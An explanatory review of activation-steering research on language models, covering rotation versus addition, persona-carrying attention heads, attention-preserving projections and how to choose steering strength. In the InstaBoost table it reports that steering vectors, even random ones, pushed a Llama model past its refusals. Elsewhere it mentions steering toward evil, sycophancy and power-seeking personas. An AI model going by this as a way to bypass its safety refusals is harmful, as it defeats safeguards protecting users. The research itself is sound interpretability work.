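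The paper's best evidence for rotation is a comparison without the gate. You et al. increased the strength of rotation and addition in ten steps and measured the effective rank of the activations, roughly the number of dimensions over which they spread. When each method had reduced the effective rank by about 50, rotation gave multiple-choice accuracy 8 to 10 points higher than addition. However, two methods that reduce the rank equally may still turn the activations by different angles, so the norm may not be the cause of the gap.

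*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) also supports rotation. In its safety tests, a norm-preserving update defended against harmful prompts better than a matched additive one. This shows a stronger steering effect, but coherence could still have suffered equally under both updates.

### Whether concepts lie in the direction

Aparin and Gaintseva tested the assumptions behind rotation in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, two sets of film reviews labelled for sentiment, and a set of online comments labelled for toxicity.

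They trained linear classifiers, or probes, to recognise each concept from the raw activation, the activation scaled to length 1, or the activation's length (its norm) alone. For one of the sentiment datasets in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were right 92.5 per cent of the time on raw activations, 92.4 per cent on scaled ones and 53.4 per cent on the norm alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling the activations never changed accuracy by more than a percentage point. Probes on the norm alone scored between 45 and 58 per cent, close to chance.

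You et al. found something similar in Llama, where the average norms for truthful and false answers differed by less than 1 per cent at each layer. The first step of the argument therefore holds for these concepts. The evidence is weaker for truthfulness in Gemma, where even the probe on raw activations reached only 57.6 per cent, so there was little information to lose. Probes also show only where information about a concept lies, so the norm could still affect how well the model writes.

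### The same direction at different lengths

To find out whether it does, Aparin and Gaintseva steered activations to the same direction and varied only their norm. For a target cosine γ, the steered activation is

h′ = β‖h‖ ( γs + √(1 − γ²) v )

where v is the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to s, and β multiplies the norm. With β = 1 this is a pure rotation. Addition reaches the same direction if the coefficient suits the token, but it leaves the perpendicular part as it was, so the norm grows by a factor of √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²), where c is the starting cosine.

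Take the earlier example of an activation with a norm of 100 and a cosine of 0.10, and set a target cosine of 0.70.

| Method | Component along s | Perpendicular component | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Rotation | 70 | 71.4 | 100 |
| Rotation with β = 1.2 | 84 | 85.7 | 120 |
| Adding 87.5s | 97.5 | 99.5 | 139 |

The norm grows much less at lower targets. Addition lengthens the same starting activation by 4 per cent at a target of 0.3 and by 15 per cent at 0.5. Norms already vary about this much between generated tokens in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, so the second step of the argument is weak at moderate strengths.

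Aparin and Gaintseva tried four values of β at each of four target cosines, steering three-quarters of the way through each model's layers. They measured each steered model's perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and divided it by the unsteered model's perplexity. The last column shows how much a pure rotation improved the target behaviour, in percentage points.

| Target cosine | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Gain in behaviour at β = 1.0 |
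|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

At a target of 0.7, raising the norm by 20 per cent (β = 1.2) cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity in every split of the data. This is strong evidence against keeping the norm strictly constant during a large turn. The best norm may be higher, since 1.2 was the largest multiple tested. At a target of 0.1, the choice of norm made almost no difference.

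Most of the damage remained even with the extra length, as perplexity was still 83.5 times the baseline. The pure rotation increased cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) by about 5.0 and the longer version by about 4.4, so the extra length removed only about 12 per cent of the increase. The reduction was also about 12 per cent at a target of 0.5. These percentages are approximate because the published ratios are averages over many runs, but they suggest that the rotation itself causes most of the damage.

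The norm also matters most at strengths few people would want to use. Pure rotation to a cosine of 0.3 improved behaviour almost as much as rotation to 0.5, with far lower perplexity. At 0.7, the improvement was smaller and perplexity was 151.8 times the baseline. Changing β altered the improvement by at most 2.5 points at any target cosine, so the extra length did not reduce the damage by weakening the steering.

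A direct comparison of rotation and addition is consistent with this. Addition used a separate coefficient for each token, so it reached exactly the same direction as rotation. The two methods gave similar results at low targets, but at high targets addition usually had much lower perplexity and preserved more of the model's accuracy on MMLU.

The result was different for ordinary addition, which uses one coefficient for every token. Rescaling each activation to its original norm afterwards changed little. The online summary, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle*, reports that rescaling worsens generation quality, but the paper describes the gap as small. Someone who already uses a single coefficient therefore has little to gain from restoring the norm, and the benefit of extra length may depend on how far the method rotates each token's activation.

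These experiments used one random seed, two folds and a single layer in each model. The paper reports 70 folds at each target, but seven models, four datasets and two folds make 56, and it does not explain the difference. The main measure of damage is perplexity on human text, and a model that does 1.8 times better on it won't necessarily write more coherent answers of its own.

### Different directions at the same length

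Other comparisons in the same paper hold the norm fixed and vary the direction. One method adds the same vector to every token and then restores the norm, while another rotates every token by the same angle. Aparin and Gaintseva adjusted both methods to reach the same target average cosine. When the target was high, the equal-angle rotation led to much higher perplexity.

The first token of the text may explain why uniform rotation does more damage than adding a fixed vector. In Llama and Qwen models, that token's activation has a very large norm, so adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, while rotating by a fixed angle turns it as far as any other. Uniform rotation would be especially harmful if the model depends on that direction staying nearly the same. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the gap more generally to how the two methods distribute rotation across tokens, and they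 did not test the first token separately.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) argues that setting one target cosine for all tokens forces those that start almost perpendicular to the steering direction to turn a long way, which can disturb unrelated features even at constant norm. The paper instead multiplies the target by the absolute value of each token's starting cosine, so that tokens unrelated to the concept get a lower target.

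Even the norm and the cosine together do not determine the steered activation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vast number of directions make the same angle with s. Rotation along the shortest path picks the one that keeps v, the direction of the perpendicular part. Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether this choice matters by tilting v towards some other direction q, perpendicular to both s and v:

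h′ = ‖h‖ ( γs + √(1 − γ²) (v cos δ + q sin δ) )

The norm and the cosine with s are the same for every δ. A tilt of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, raised perplexity by 5 or 6 per cent, and a tilt of 0.2 radians raised it by 22 or 23 per cent. The damage was greatest when q was a direction along which activations naturally vary a lot. The 0.2-radian tilt then raised perplexity by 43 per cent one way and 32 per cent the other. The breakdown by type of direction used only eight combinations, two of them with these high-variance directions, so the differences between types are uncertain. But the overall result is the clearest evidence that a change in direction can damage a model's predictions even when the norm and the alignment with the concept stay the same.

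If some directions are more harmful than others, the shortest path may not be the safest. A method called COAST searches for a better one. As *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) sets it out, COAST fixes the norm and the target cosine, then chooses the unit vector x that minimises

(x − h/‖h‖)ᵀ Σ (x − h/‖h‖)

The matrix Σ, computed from a reference set of activations, gives more weight to changes along directions the model uses heavily. COAST will therefore make a longer turn if that disturbs those directions less.

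### What the extra length may do

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize, but did not test, that a token's norm limits how much information its activation can hold. Rotation to a cosine of 0.70 shrinks the perpendicular component from 99.5 to 71.4, and that component carries everything except the steered concept, such as topic and grammar. On their account, a longer activation can hold the concept without losing the other information.

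Normalisation makes the simplest version of the hypothesis hard to accept. The next layer rescales its input, so the activation of norm 139 from the example shrinks back to 100 and its components become 70 and 71.4, the same as after a pure rotation. The next attention or feed-forward part therefore receives almost exactly the same vector with or without the extra length, and context makes up no more of it in one case than in the other.

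Addition and rotation affect later layers differently because each layer adds its output to the stream as it was before rescaling. If a later layer adds an output of length 50 at right angles to the stream, it turns the rotated stream, which has norm 100, by 27 degrees, but turns the stream produced by addition, which has norm 139, by only 20. Before steering, the component of the stream perpendicular to the steering vector was about twice as long as that output. Addition leaves this ratio unchanged, while rotation reduces it to 1.4. Addition therefore keeps the usual balance between what earlier layers wrote about the context and what later layers contribute.

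So the norm probably matters because it changes how much later layers' updates affect the residual stream. If a strongly steered activation is unlike anything in training, later layers may produce poor outputs, which have a smaller relative effect on the stream when its norm is larger. This is an inference from how transformers work, and no experiment described here has tested it. It would explain why the norm matters little at low targets, where later layers still receive fairly ordinary input.

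If this explanation is right, a moderate increase in norm should help, but a very large one should do harm, because the later layers would then contribute almost nothing. The benefit should also shrink as the intervention moves towards the end of the model. It should vanish after the last layer, where only the final normalisation step and the decoder remain, so rotation and matched addition should give nearly identical outputs. Aparin and Gaintseva steered only at three-quarters depth, but running the same code at several layers would show whether the benefit shrinks with depth.

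## Whether the site of the intervention causes the damage

The experiments with fixed norms suggest that turning an activation causes most of the damage, which would mean that something about the direction of the turn is harmful. Izawa and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from computing and adding the vector in the residual stream, as researchers usually do. The residual stream also carries facts, grammar and topic, so a vector taken from it may contain much besides the intended trait. A larger α amplifies this noise along with the trait. They propose steering only the few components where the trait arises.

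α multiplies only the vector, so it does not amplify the unrelated contents of the stream. The noise must therefore differ between the positive and negative examples, since the subtraction cancels what they share. If one set of system prompts asks for jokes and the other does not, the answers may also differ in length, punctuation and how closely they stick to the question, and a difference of means keeps all of these differences.

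### Finding the heads that carry a persona

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head i gathers information from earlier tokens into an output oᵢ, and a fixed matrix Wᵢ converts this output into a vector that joins the residual stream:

attention output = o₁W₁ + o₂W₂ + … + o_H W_H

Izawa and colleagues computed persona vectors at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward part, then compared the vectors across layers by cosine similarity. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually through the early layers. It turned sharply after the attention part of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, then stayed nearly constant through the remaining layers. Steering tests identified the same layers. At α = 2.5, adding the vector to the output of these attention parts raised the trait score substantially, while adding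 it to the output of a feed-forward part did very little in any layer.

They then scored each head in the chosen layer. If vᵢ is the persona vector of head i after conversion by Wᵢ, and v_att is the sum of these vectors over all heads, the head's contribution score is the dot product

sᵢ = vᵢ · v_att

The scores add up to the squared length of v_att, so each one gives a head's share of the total. If v_att has length 10, the total is 100, and a head with a score of 40 supplies 40 per cent of it. A head that works against the persona has a negative score.

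A few heads, which Izawa and colleagues call style modulation heads, had much higher scores than the rest. In Llama, the same three stood out for all six personas. In Qwen, another three did, although the researchers used different heads, in layer 19, to steer hallucination. When they set the outputs of the high-scoring heads in three layers to zero, the models largely stopped showing the persona specified in the system prompt, but coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Removing random heads had no such effect on the persona. The models therefore rely on these heads for style and can write coherently without them, but this doesn't show that the heads can be steered strongly without degrading the output.

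### Trait against coherence at each site

Izawa and colleagues compared sites by steering each one over a range of coefficients and plotting the trait score against coherence. To summarise each curve, they took the best trait score available with coherence above a floor, and averaged it as the floor rose from 80 to the highest level that every site could reach. They also computed a stricter version from a lower envelope of the same points. The table gives both measures for two personas they tried to amplify. It has no row for feed-forward outputs because they left those out of this comparison.

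| Where the vector comes from | Humour, Qwen | Humour, Qwen (strict) | Loser, Llama | Loser, Llama (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after the feed-forward part | 17.8 | 10.7 | 40.4 | 10.9 |
| Stream after the attention part | 29.6 | 12.4 | 45.6 | 20.5 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 13.3 | 50.6 | 24.9 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 40.8 | 53.8 | 23.2 |

For humour in Qwen, even the strict score for the three heads is higher than the ordinary score for anything else in the table. For the "loser" persona in Llama, the heads and the whole attention output have similar scores, and which is higher depends on the version of the score.

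The researchers tried both to amplify and to suppress the six personas, which gave twelve comparisons for each model. On the ordinary score, the three heads did best in eleven comparisons in Qwen and nine in Llama. Their advantage was most consistent for suppression. The three exceptions in Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where a vector from the stream after the attention part did best. For hallucination, that vector scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads.

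### A cleaner vector or a smaller push

A vector from three heads is probably shorter than one from the whole residual stream, so the same α would give a smaller push. For humour in Qwen, a smaller push can't fully explain the difference between the curves. If steering the heads only moved activations less far in the same direction, lowering α in the residual stream would produce the same trait score at the same coherence, and the curves would coincide. They are far apart, so the direction must matter.

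But two vectors that produce the same amount of the trait may move activations by different distances. Suppose a vector from the residual stream has a component of length 6 that produces the trait and one of length 8, at right angles to it, that does not. Its total length is 10. A clean vector, with only the first component, would produce the same amount of the trait at length 6. If the clean vector gives better text, that might be because the unrelated component did specific damage, or because any movement does damage and the clean vector moves activations less. Izawa and colleagues did not compare vectors at equal length. One way to separate the two explanations would be to add a random component of length 8 to the clean vector and see whether the text gets as bad as with the original.

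The experiment is also weaker evidence about the site than its framing suggests. The attention output is added to the residual stream, so adding a vector to that output gives the same sum as adding it to the stream immediately afterwards. The same is true of the heads, because each Wᵢ is a linear map. The vector therefore enters the model at the same point in the last three rows of the table, and only its content and length differ. Summing the three heads' persona vectors once and adding the result to the residual stream would produce the same text. Izawa and colleagues therefore found a better vector for most of their personas, rather than a better site.

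The choice of layer may have favoured the heads too. The researchers picked the layer where steering the attention output worked best, which in Llama was layer 14. Their earlier residual-stream experiments on Llama used layer 16, and steering the stream might have worked better there. The choice of layer can't explain the humour result in Qwen, where layer 20 was both the best layer for steering the attention output and the one used in the earlier residual-stream experiments.

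Noise in the vector is a plausible cause of some of the damage, but not all the results fit this explanation. Steering the residual stream worked better than steering the attention heads for hallucination in Llama, which suggests that the discarded part of the vector sometimes carries useful signal. When the researchers amplified harmful traits, steering the stream also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did.

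The remedy may need changes for other models. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they were spread over several layers. Gemma stayed coherent at its highest trait scores even when the researchers steered whole attention outputs, so a more selective method had little damage to prevent in that model.

### How steering disturbs attention

Noise in the vector is one possible explanation for the damage. A more specific one is that steering changes which earlier tokens the model attends to. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) study this effect in a kind of steering that acts only on attention.

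A head computes a query for the current token and a key for every token it can look back at. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by √d (where d is the number of entries in each), is that token's attention score. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Luo and colleagues add λr to the queries, where r is the difference between the mean queries on positive and negative examples and λ is the strength. This multiplies the ratio of the weights of any two tokens, with keys k₁ and k₂, by

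exp( λ r · (k₁ − k₂) / √d )

The formula has the same form as the one that reweights output tokens in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, so here too, only differences matter, in this case the differences between keys.

For example, suppose an attention head puts 80 per cent of its attention on the price in a maths problem and 20 per cent on everything else, a ratio of 4 to 1. If steering lowers the price's score by 1 relative to the rest, the ratio falls to 1.47 to 1 and the price's share falls to 60 per cent. If steering lowers the score by 2, the share falls to 35 per cent.

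Attention is usually concentrated on a few tokens. Luo and colleagues found that in prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 per cent of a head's attention. They call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. They then counted each head at each generated token as one case. With a power-seeking vector at λ = 4 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the focus tokens lost at least a tenth of the head's total attention in 31 per cent of cases.

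In one problem, a pizza delivery cost $15 and the task was to find the total with a tip. The steered model answered that the cost of the pizza was not provided. At λ = 5, it made this kind of error, wrongly treating information as missing, on 11 of 100 GSM8K problems. The unsteered model never did this, and accuracy fell from 75 to 53 per cent with steering.

### Projecting the vector away from the keys

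Removing every part of r that changes attention would remove the steering as well as the damage, because a query only determines attention weights. When Luo and colleagues tried an approximate version, removing just the directions that accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the effect on behaviour.

Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes less. They run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary prompts and record the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens. A limited set of directions accounts for most of these differences. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the new vector is

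r′ = r − UUᵀr

The resulting vector, r′, is at right angles to all of them, so it leaves the balance between focus and tail roughly unchanged. It can still move attention from one focus token to another, and Luo and colleagues think this is how it continues to steer the model. They use r′ only in the 20 per cent of heads where r would disturb the balance most, and keep r in the others.

Several versions were compared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at λ = 4. The steering score measures truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, and accuracy is averaged over HellaSwag and GSM8K.

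| Intervention | Steering score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Original vector in every head | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Original vector, shortened in the risky heads | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| Original vector, risky heads left alone | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

The third row is the control that the experiment on style modulation heads lacks. The vectors in the risky heads had the same length as SKOP's, and the steering score was almost the same, but accuracy was 26 points lower. SKOP's advantage therefore comes from the direction of the vector rather than its length.

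Luo and colleagues also applied the two parts of the vector separately, in the risky heads only, after lengthening the part that SKOP removes to match the part it keeps. Both parts steered about equally well, with scores of 52.3 and 53.5, but accuracy was 28.2 with the removed part and 66.9 with the kept part. The focus tokens lost at least a tenth of the attention in 56.5 per cent of cases with the removed part, compared with 11.8 per cent with the kept part.

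This is good evidence about what causes the damage, at least when steering queries. An altered query can affect the output only by changing attention, so the damage must come through attention, and most of it accompanies the shift from focus to tail. However, SKOP is still 10 points below the unsteered model.

The size of SKOP's benefit in ordinary use is less certain. In the main benchmarks, GSM8K accuracy was 75.2 per cent without steering, 66.6 with SKOP, 22.5 with the original query vectors and 14.0 with Contrastive Activation Addition. The results for Gemma-9B-IT were similar. But Luo and colleagues applied the additive methods at every layer and chose each strength only by its steering score. Contrastive Activation Addition normally uses one layer, and a lower strength would probably have done less harm.

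SKOP also helped with long prompts, which have more tail tokens to draw attention away. In a test that hid a fact in 16,000 tokens of text, the unsteered model retrieved it 97.8 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 72.6 per cent with the original query vectors and 88.2 per cent with SKOP. The test covered one model and one steering task, which was to put the response in quotation marks.

The explanation is harder to apply to vectors added to the residual stream, which also change the keys, the values and the input to the feed-forward layers. Luo and colleagues' algebra suggests one way that steering could disturb attention. If the attention input of every token receives the same vector, the change in the keys adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. If only the response tokens receive the vector, as in Contrastive Activation Addition, only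 their keys change, and attention could drift towards or away from the prompt as the response grows. A direct test would be to steer the residual stream while copying the attention weights from an unsteered run on the same tokens. If the text stayed coherent, disturbed attention would be the main cause of the damage.

### Raising attention to an instruction

Guardieiro and colleagues change attention on purpose, without adding a vector to the activations. Their method, Instruction Attention Boosting (InstaBoost), puts an instruction before the user's question and adds a constant B to the attention scores of its tokens, in every head and layer. This multiplies their weights by M = e^B before softmax rescales them. An instruction that had 10 per cent of a head's attention gets 36 per cent at M = 5 and 68 per cent at M = 19. The other tokens split the rest in the same proportions as before.

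Guardieiro and colleagues increased the strength of each method on a sadness task and a set of questions about power. Fluency fell sharply with difference-of-means vectors, while InstaBoost's fluency and relevance declined only slightly. On the question about art, a difference-of-means vector at 0.6 scored 0 for both fluency and relevance. InstaBoost scored 2 for both at M = 3, and 1 for fluency and 2 for relevance at M = 19.

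These curves plot strength on an arbitrary common axis, with M values from 3 to 19 rescaled to 0.1 to 0.9, so equal positions don't necessarily mean equally strong interventions. A fairer comparison uses each method's most successful setting within the fluency limit of 1 out of 2. The table gives the share of successful answers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Emotions | AI personas | Jailbreaking |
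|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 69.3% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| Difference of means | 52.7% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Random vector | 3.3% | 25.5% | 82.5% |
| InstaBoost | 88.0% | 92.5% | 59.4% |

The difference-of-means row may contain an error. Its results are identical to another vector method's in all five of the paper's task categories, although the text describes the two as doing well on different tasks. Success in the jailbreaking column is also hard to interpret, because a random vector got the model past its refusals more often than any method designed to do so.

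InstaBoost starts with an advantage on emotions and personas because the instruction alone succeeds most of the time, so the boost has little to add. The result supports using a boosted instruction when someone can state the behaviour in words, but it doesn't explain why the vectors damage fluency. Guardieiro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that vectors push activations into states unlike any that occurred in training, while a change in attention only reweights information that is already there.

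SpotLight, the attention method that produced a sad answer about art and ignored the question, gives better evidence about the cause. It raises the instruction's share of attention to a fixed minimum, which Guardieiro and colleagues think can leave too little attention for the question. The steered model that could not find the price of a pizza failed in a similar way. Disturbed attention is therefore a good explanation for answers that lose track of the prompt. The evidence that it also causes repetition and broken grammar is much weaker, because Luo and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy, not the coherence of the text.

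## Choosing and lowering the strength

A cleaner vector or a better layer may allow stronger steering before the output degrades, but practitioners still have to choose a strength. Most use the same coefficient for every prompt and token, which they pick by testing a range of values.

### Choosing a single coefficient

Taimeskhanov and colleagues base a two-step procedure on their theorems. The first step is to find α*, the largest strength at which the model shows no clear degeneration, meaning that probability has concentrated on a few tokens or that the output barely depends on the prompt. The second step is to search between 0 and α* for the strength that produces the most of the target behaviour while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

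The first step takes little compute, because both signs of degeneration show up in the next-token probabilities. If a question about Peru and a request for a poem lead to almost the same probabilities, α is too large. Setting the range of the sweep relative to the norm of the activations also helps. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* tries eight strengths between 0.05 and 0.5 of the mean norm at each of 28 layers, for 224 settings in all. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, sweeps strengths up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only 500 in a Qwen model, whose activations have smaller norms.

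The second step depends on the measure of quality used for the budget. Cross-entropy is a doubtful choice because it can rise when steering works as intended. Herbster and colleagues apply the same step with a judge's coherence score instead. They choose the combination of layer, coefficient and steered positions with the highest trait score among those that keep at least 90 per cent of the baseline's coherence.

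*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a simpler rule for sparse-autoencoder features. For each feature, it tests 15 strengths and chooses the highest one that keeps the model's incoherence score at or below 10 per cent. This choice maximises the behaviour only if the behaviour is still increasing at that strength. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) treats quality more informally, and in some settings rejects the best-scoring coefficient because that coefficient did worse in checks for side effects.

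### How the budget changes the choice

The scores in this table are invented. They show a sweep of one steering vector, with trait and coherence scored from 0 to 100.

| α | Trait | Coherence | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 92 | 1% |
| 1 | 38 | 91 | 2% |
| 2 | 55 | 88 | 4% |
| 3 | 68 | 84 | 9% |
| 4 | 76 | 76 | 18% |
| 5 | 79 | 61 | 37% |
| 6 | 70 | 38 | 66% |
| 8 | 31 | 9 | 94% |

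Suppose the first step rules out coefficients 6 and 8, where most answers are incoherent. With no limit on coherence loss, the best remaining coefficient is 5, which has the highest trait score, but more than a third of its answers are incoherent. The 90 per cent rule requires a coherence of at least 82.8 and selects α = 3. A 95 per cent rule requires 87.4 and selects α = 2, which lowers the trait score by 13 points. An 80 per cent rule selects α = 4.

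The selected strength depends on the baseline as well as the percentage. If a model prompted to show the trait scores only 84 for coherence, perhaps because the judge marks the trait down, the 90 per cent threshold is 75.6 and the rule selects a strength of 4 instead of 3.

Noise can also change the result. If individual answers' scores have a standard deviation of 15, an average over 40 prompts has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The coherence of 84 at α = 3 is only 1.2 points above the limit, so a different set of 40 prompts could easily give a score below it. It is safer to choose a coefficient that passes by a clear margin, or to test more prompts near the limit.

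### Held-out prompts and long answers

Scores in a sweep are noisy, so the coefficient with the best score has often benefited from chance and will tend to do worse on new prompts, as many of Raj's selected settings did. To get an unbiased estimate of its performance, researchers need one set of prompts to build the vector, a second to choose the coefficient and a third to test it.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this plan. It builds a preliminary vector from 180 training examples, chooses the coefficient on another 120 and keeps the test set separate. The aim is to match a particular country's values rather than to maximise a behaviour, so it selects the coefficient that brings the model's answers closest to that country's position in the World Values Survey, which a larger coefficient could overshoot.

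*Playing Devil's Advocate* uses half of its questions for tuning and the other half for testing. For each vector, it selects the coefficient whose effect differs most from the average effect of ten random vectors at the same coefficient. This comparison removes the change that adding any vector of that size would cause. It repeats the tuning with five random seeds, keeps the coefficient selected most often, and tests it with three seeds.

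The answers in the sweep also need to be as long as those the model will write in use. Suppose that at some strength each new token has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a loop that the model never leaves. About 95 per cent of 50-token answers would avoid a loop, but only 37 per cent of 1,000-token answers would. The coefficient would therefore look safe in a sweep over short answers but ruin most long ones.

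Herbster and colleagues chose settings that met the coherence rule on single answers, then used them in five-turn conversations about honesty and ten-turn conversations about compassion. But in these conversations, steering with a fixed coefficient led to a lot of repetition, both within and between turns.

### Comparing methods at equal effect

A single coefficient will be too strong for some prompts or tokens and too weak for others. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, moving a story from calm to storm was easier than moving it from storm to calm. Several methods therefore vary the strength. Their papers often report better text than with a fixed coefficient, but lowering the fixed coefficient would also improve the text.

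The invented sweep shows how this can mislead. Suppose an adaptive method replaces the fixed coefficient of 3 and scores 55 for the trait and 90 for coherence, a 6-point rise in coherence. A fixed coefficient of 2 also scores 55 for the trait, with a coherence of 88, so only 2 of the 6 points come from varying the strength, and the other 4 come from weaker steering.

A fair comparison sweeps the steering strength for each method, plots quality against behaviour, and compares quality at equal behaviour scores. A method improves the trade-off if its curve is higher, but if the curves coincide, it only selects a different point on the same curve. Heyman and Vandeputte instead compare behaviour at equal coherence, which serves the same purpose.

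Comparing an adaptive method with a fixed coefficient can mislead when the behaviour score is at its ceiling. If a fixed coefficient of 1 already makes every answer Italian, coefficients of 2 and 4 give the same score and degrade the output more. Beating a coefficient of 4 is therefore not evidence that the adaptive method helps unless it also beats a coefficient of 1.

### Lowering the strength during generation

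A model that has begun an answer in Italian will usually continue in Italian without further steering. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) use this tendency to reduce steering as an answer develops. They steered an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B towards four languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style, using a separate steering vector for each generation step.

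They began with three simple schedules for an answer of M tokens:

- Start applies the full coefficient to the first token and nothing afterwards.
- Fixed applies the same coefficient to every token.
- Dim starts at a maximum and falls in a straight line to zero, so α at step i is α_max × (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1)).

Start usually failed to maintain the behaviour. With Start steering towards Italian, the model's answer to a question about two types of desert biome began with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued as if the word were English, with "Due to the arid climate". Fixed gave strong effects, but at α = 4 the answer to the same question was nonsense made of Italian words. Dim kept most of the effect, with lower perplexity than Fixed at the same α.

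Scalena and colleagues suggest that the higher perplexity might come from over-steering text that already has the property. The comparison with Fixed doesn't prove this, because Dim also steers less in total. Dim's average coefficient is half its maximum, so Dim starting at 4 should be compared with Fixed at 2 as well as at 4. The comparison with the lower setting matters even more for the Romance languages, where Fixed was already effective at low α. A schedule that rose from zero to the same maximum would help separate the effect of timing from the effect of the total amount of steering.

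Dynamic Activation Composition replaces these schedules with a rule that measures how much difference steering would make at each step. It computes the next-token probabilities without steering, p₀, and with steering at α = 2, p₂. It keeps only the most likely tokens from each, merges the two lists and rescales both sets of probabilities over the merged list. The coefficient for that step is then

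α = min( KL(p₀ ‖ p₂), 2 ), where KL(p₀ ‖ p₂) = Σ p₀ log(p₀/p₂)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. Suppose the likely next tokens are one English word and one Italian word. Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 without steering, and 0.1 and 0.9 with it. The divergence is 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76, so the method steers almost at full strength. After a few Italian words, the lists of likely next tokens with and without steering may both contain only the same Italian word. The divergence is then zero, and the method stops steering for that token.

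In Scalena and colleagues' experiments, the dynamic rule generally lowered the coefficient sharply after the first few tokens. When they steered towards a language and an unsafe or informal style at once, the rule gave the best combination of effect and perplexity in most cases. They chose the best coefficient for each of the other schedules, so the rule's advantage was not merely due to the others being set too high. The rule takes more computation, though, because for each token the model must make an unsteered prediction and a strongly steered one for each property before its final prediction.

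Their measure of fluency weakens the result. They took text that the model had written after seeing examples of the property, and measured how much less predictable this text was for the steered model without the examples. On the desert question, the fluent English answer from Start received a penalty of 26.75, while the nonsense from Fixed at α = 4 received 5.09. The penalty therefore rises when steering fails, as well as when the text is broken. The dynamic rule's lower value could partly reflect more reliable steering. Comparing the methods at equal effect would require a separate score for the fluency of what each one wrote.

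### Staying within the distribution of examples

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (*In-Distribution Steering*, 2025) set the strength by how far an activation can move before it leaves the range of activations associated with the behaviour. They collect the activation at the last token of each prompt and divide the prompts by whether the model already shows the behaviour on them. The steering vector is the usual difference between the two groups' mean activations.

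They then reduce the activations to the few directions that explain 40 per cent of their variance, using principal component analysis (PCA). In this smaller space, they measure the Mahalanobis distance from an activation x to the positive examples:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the positive examples and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. A step along a direction in which the examples vary little therefore counts as longer than an equal step along one in which they vary a lot. The limit ε is the distance within which 95 per cent of the positive examples lie. For each token and layer, the method chooses the largest α that satisfies

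d( PCA(h + αv) ) ≤ ε

The squared distance is a quadratic function of α, so the method solves for α with the quadratic formula. If no α brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the α that brings it closest.

A two-dimensional example shows how α varies. The positive examples have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 along the steering direction, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 perpendicular to it. The steering vector has length 10, and ε is 2.5.

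| Start, along v | Start, across v | Chosen α | End, along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.46 | 14.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.66 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 15 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

The second activation starts close to the positive examples and gets a smaller push. The first two activations both end well past the mean, at the far edge of the permitted region, because the method uses the strongest push within the limit. The third is so unusual in the other direction that no strength brings it within the limit. The method is in effect the second step of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' procedure, applied to each token with distance as the quality budget.

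Vogels and colleagues compared this method with Contrastive Activation Addition at fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5. The score is the share of answers that steering corrected, out of those that lacked the behaviour. If steering made things worse, the score is negative and gives the share of good answers that steering spoiled. The table shows results for open-ended answers on refusal and a preference for immediate rewards, with perplexity in brackets.

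| Model | Refusal: adaptive | Refusal: fixed, α = 1 | Rewards: adaptive | Rewards: fixed, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 (7.85) | 0.93 (6.86) | 0.22 (3.98) | 0.22 (4.26) |
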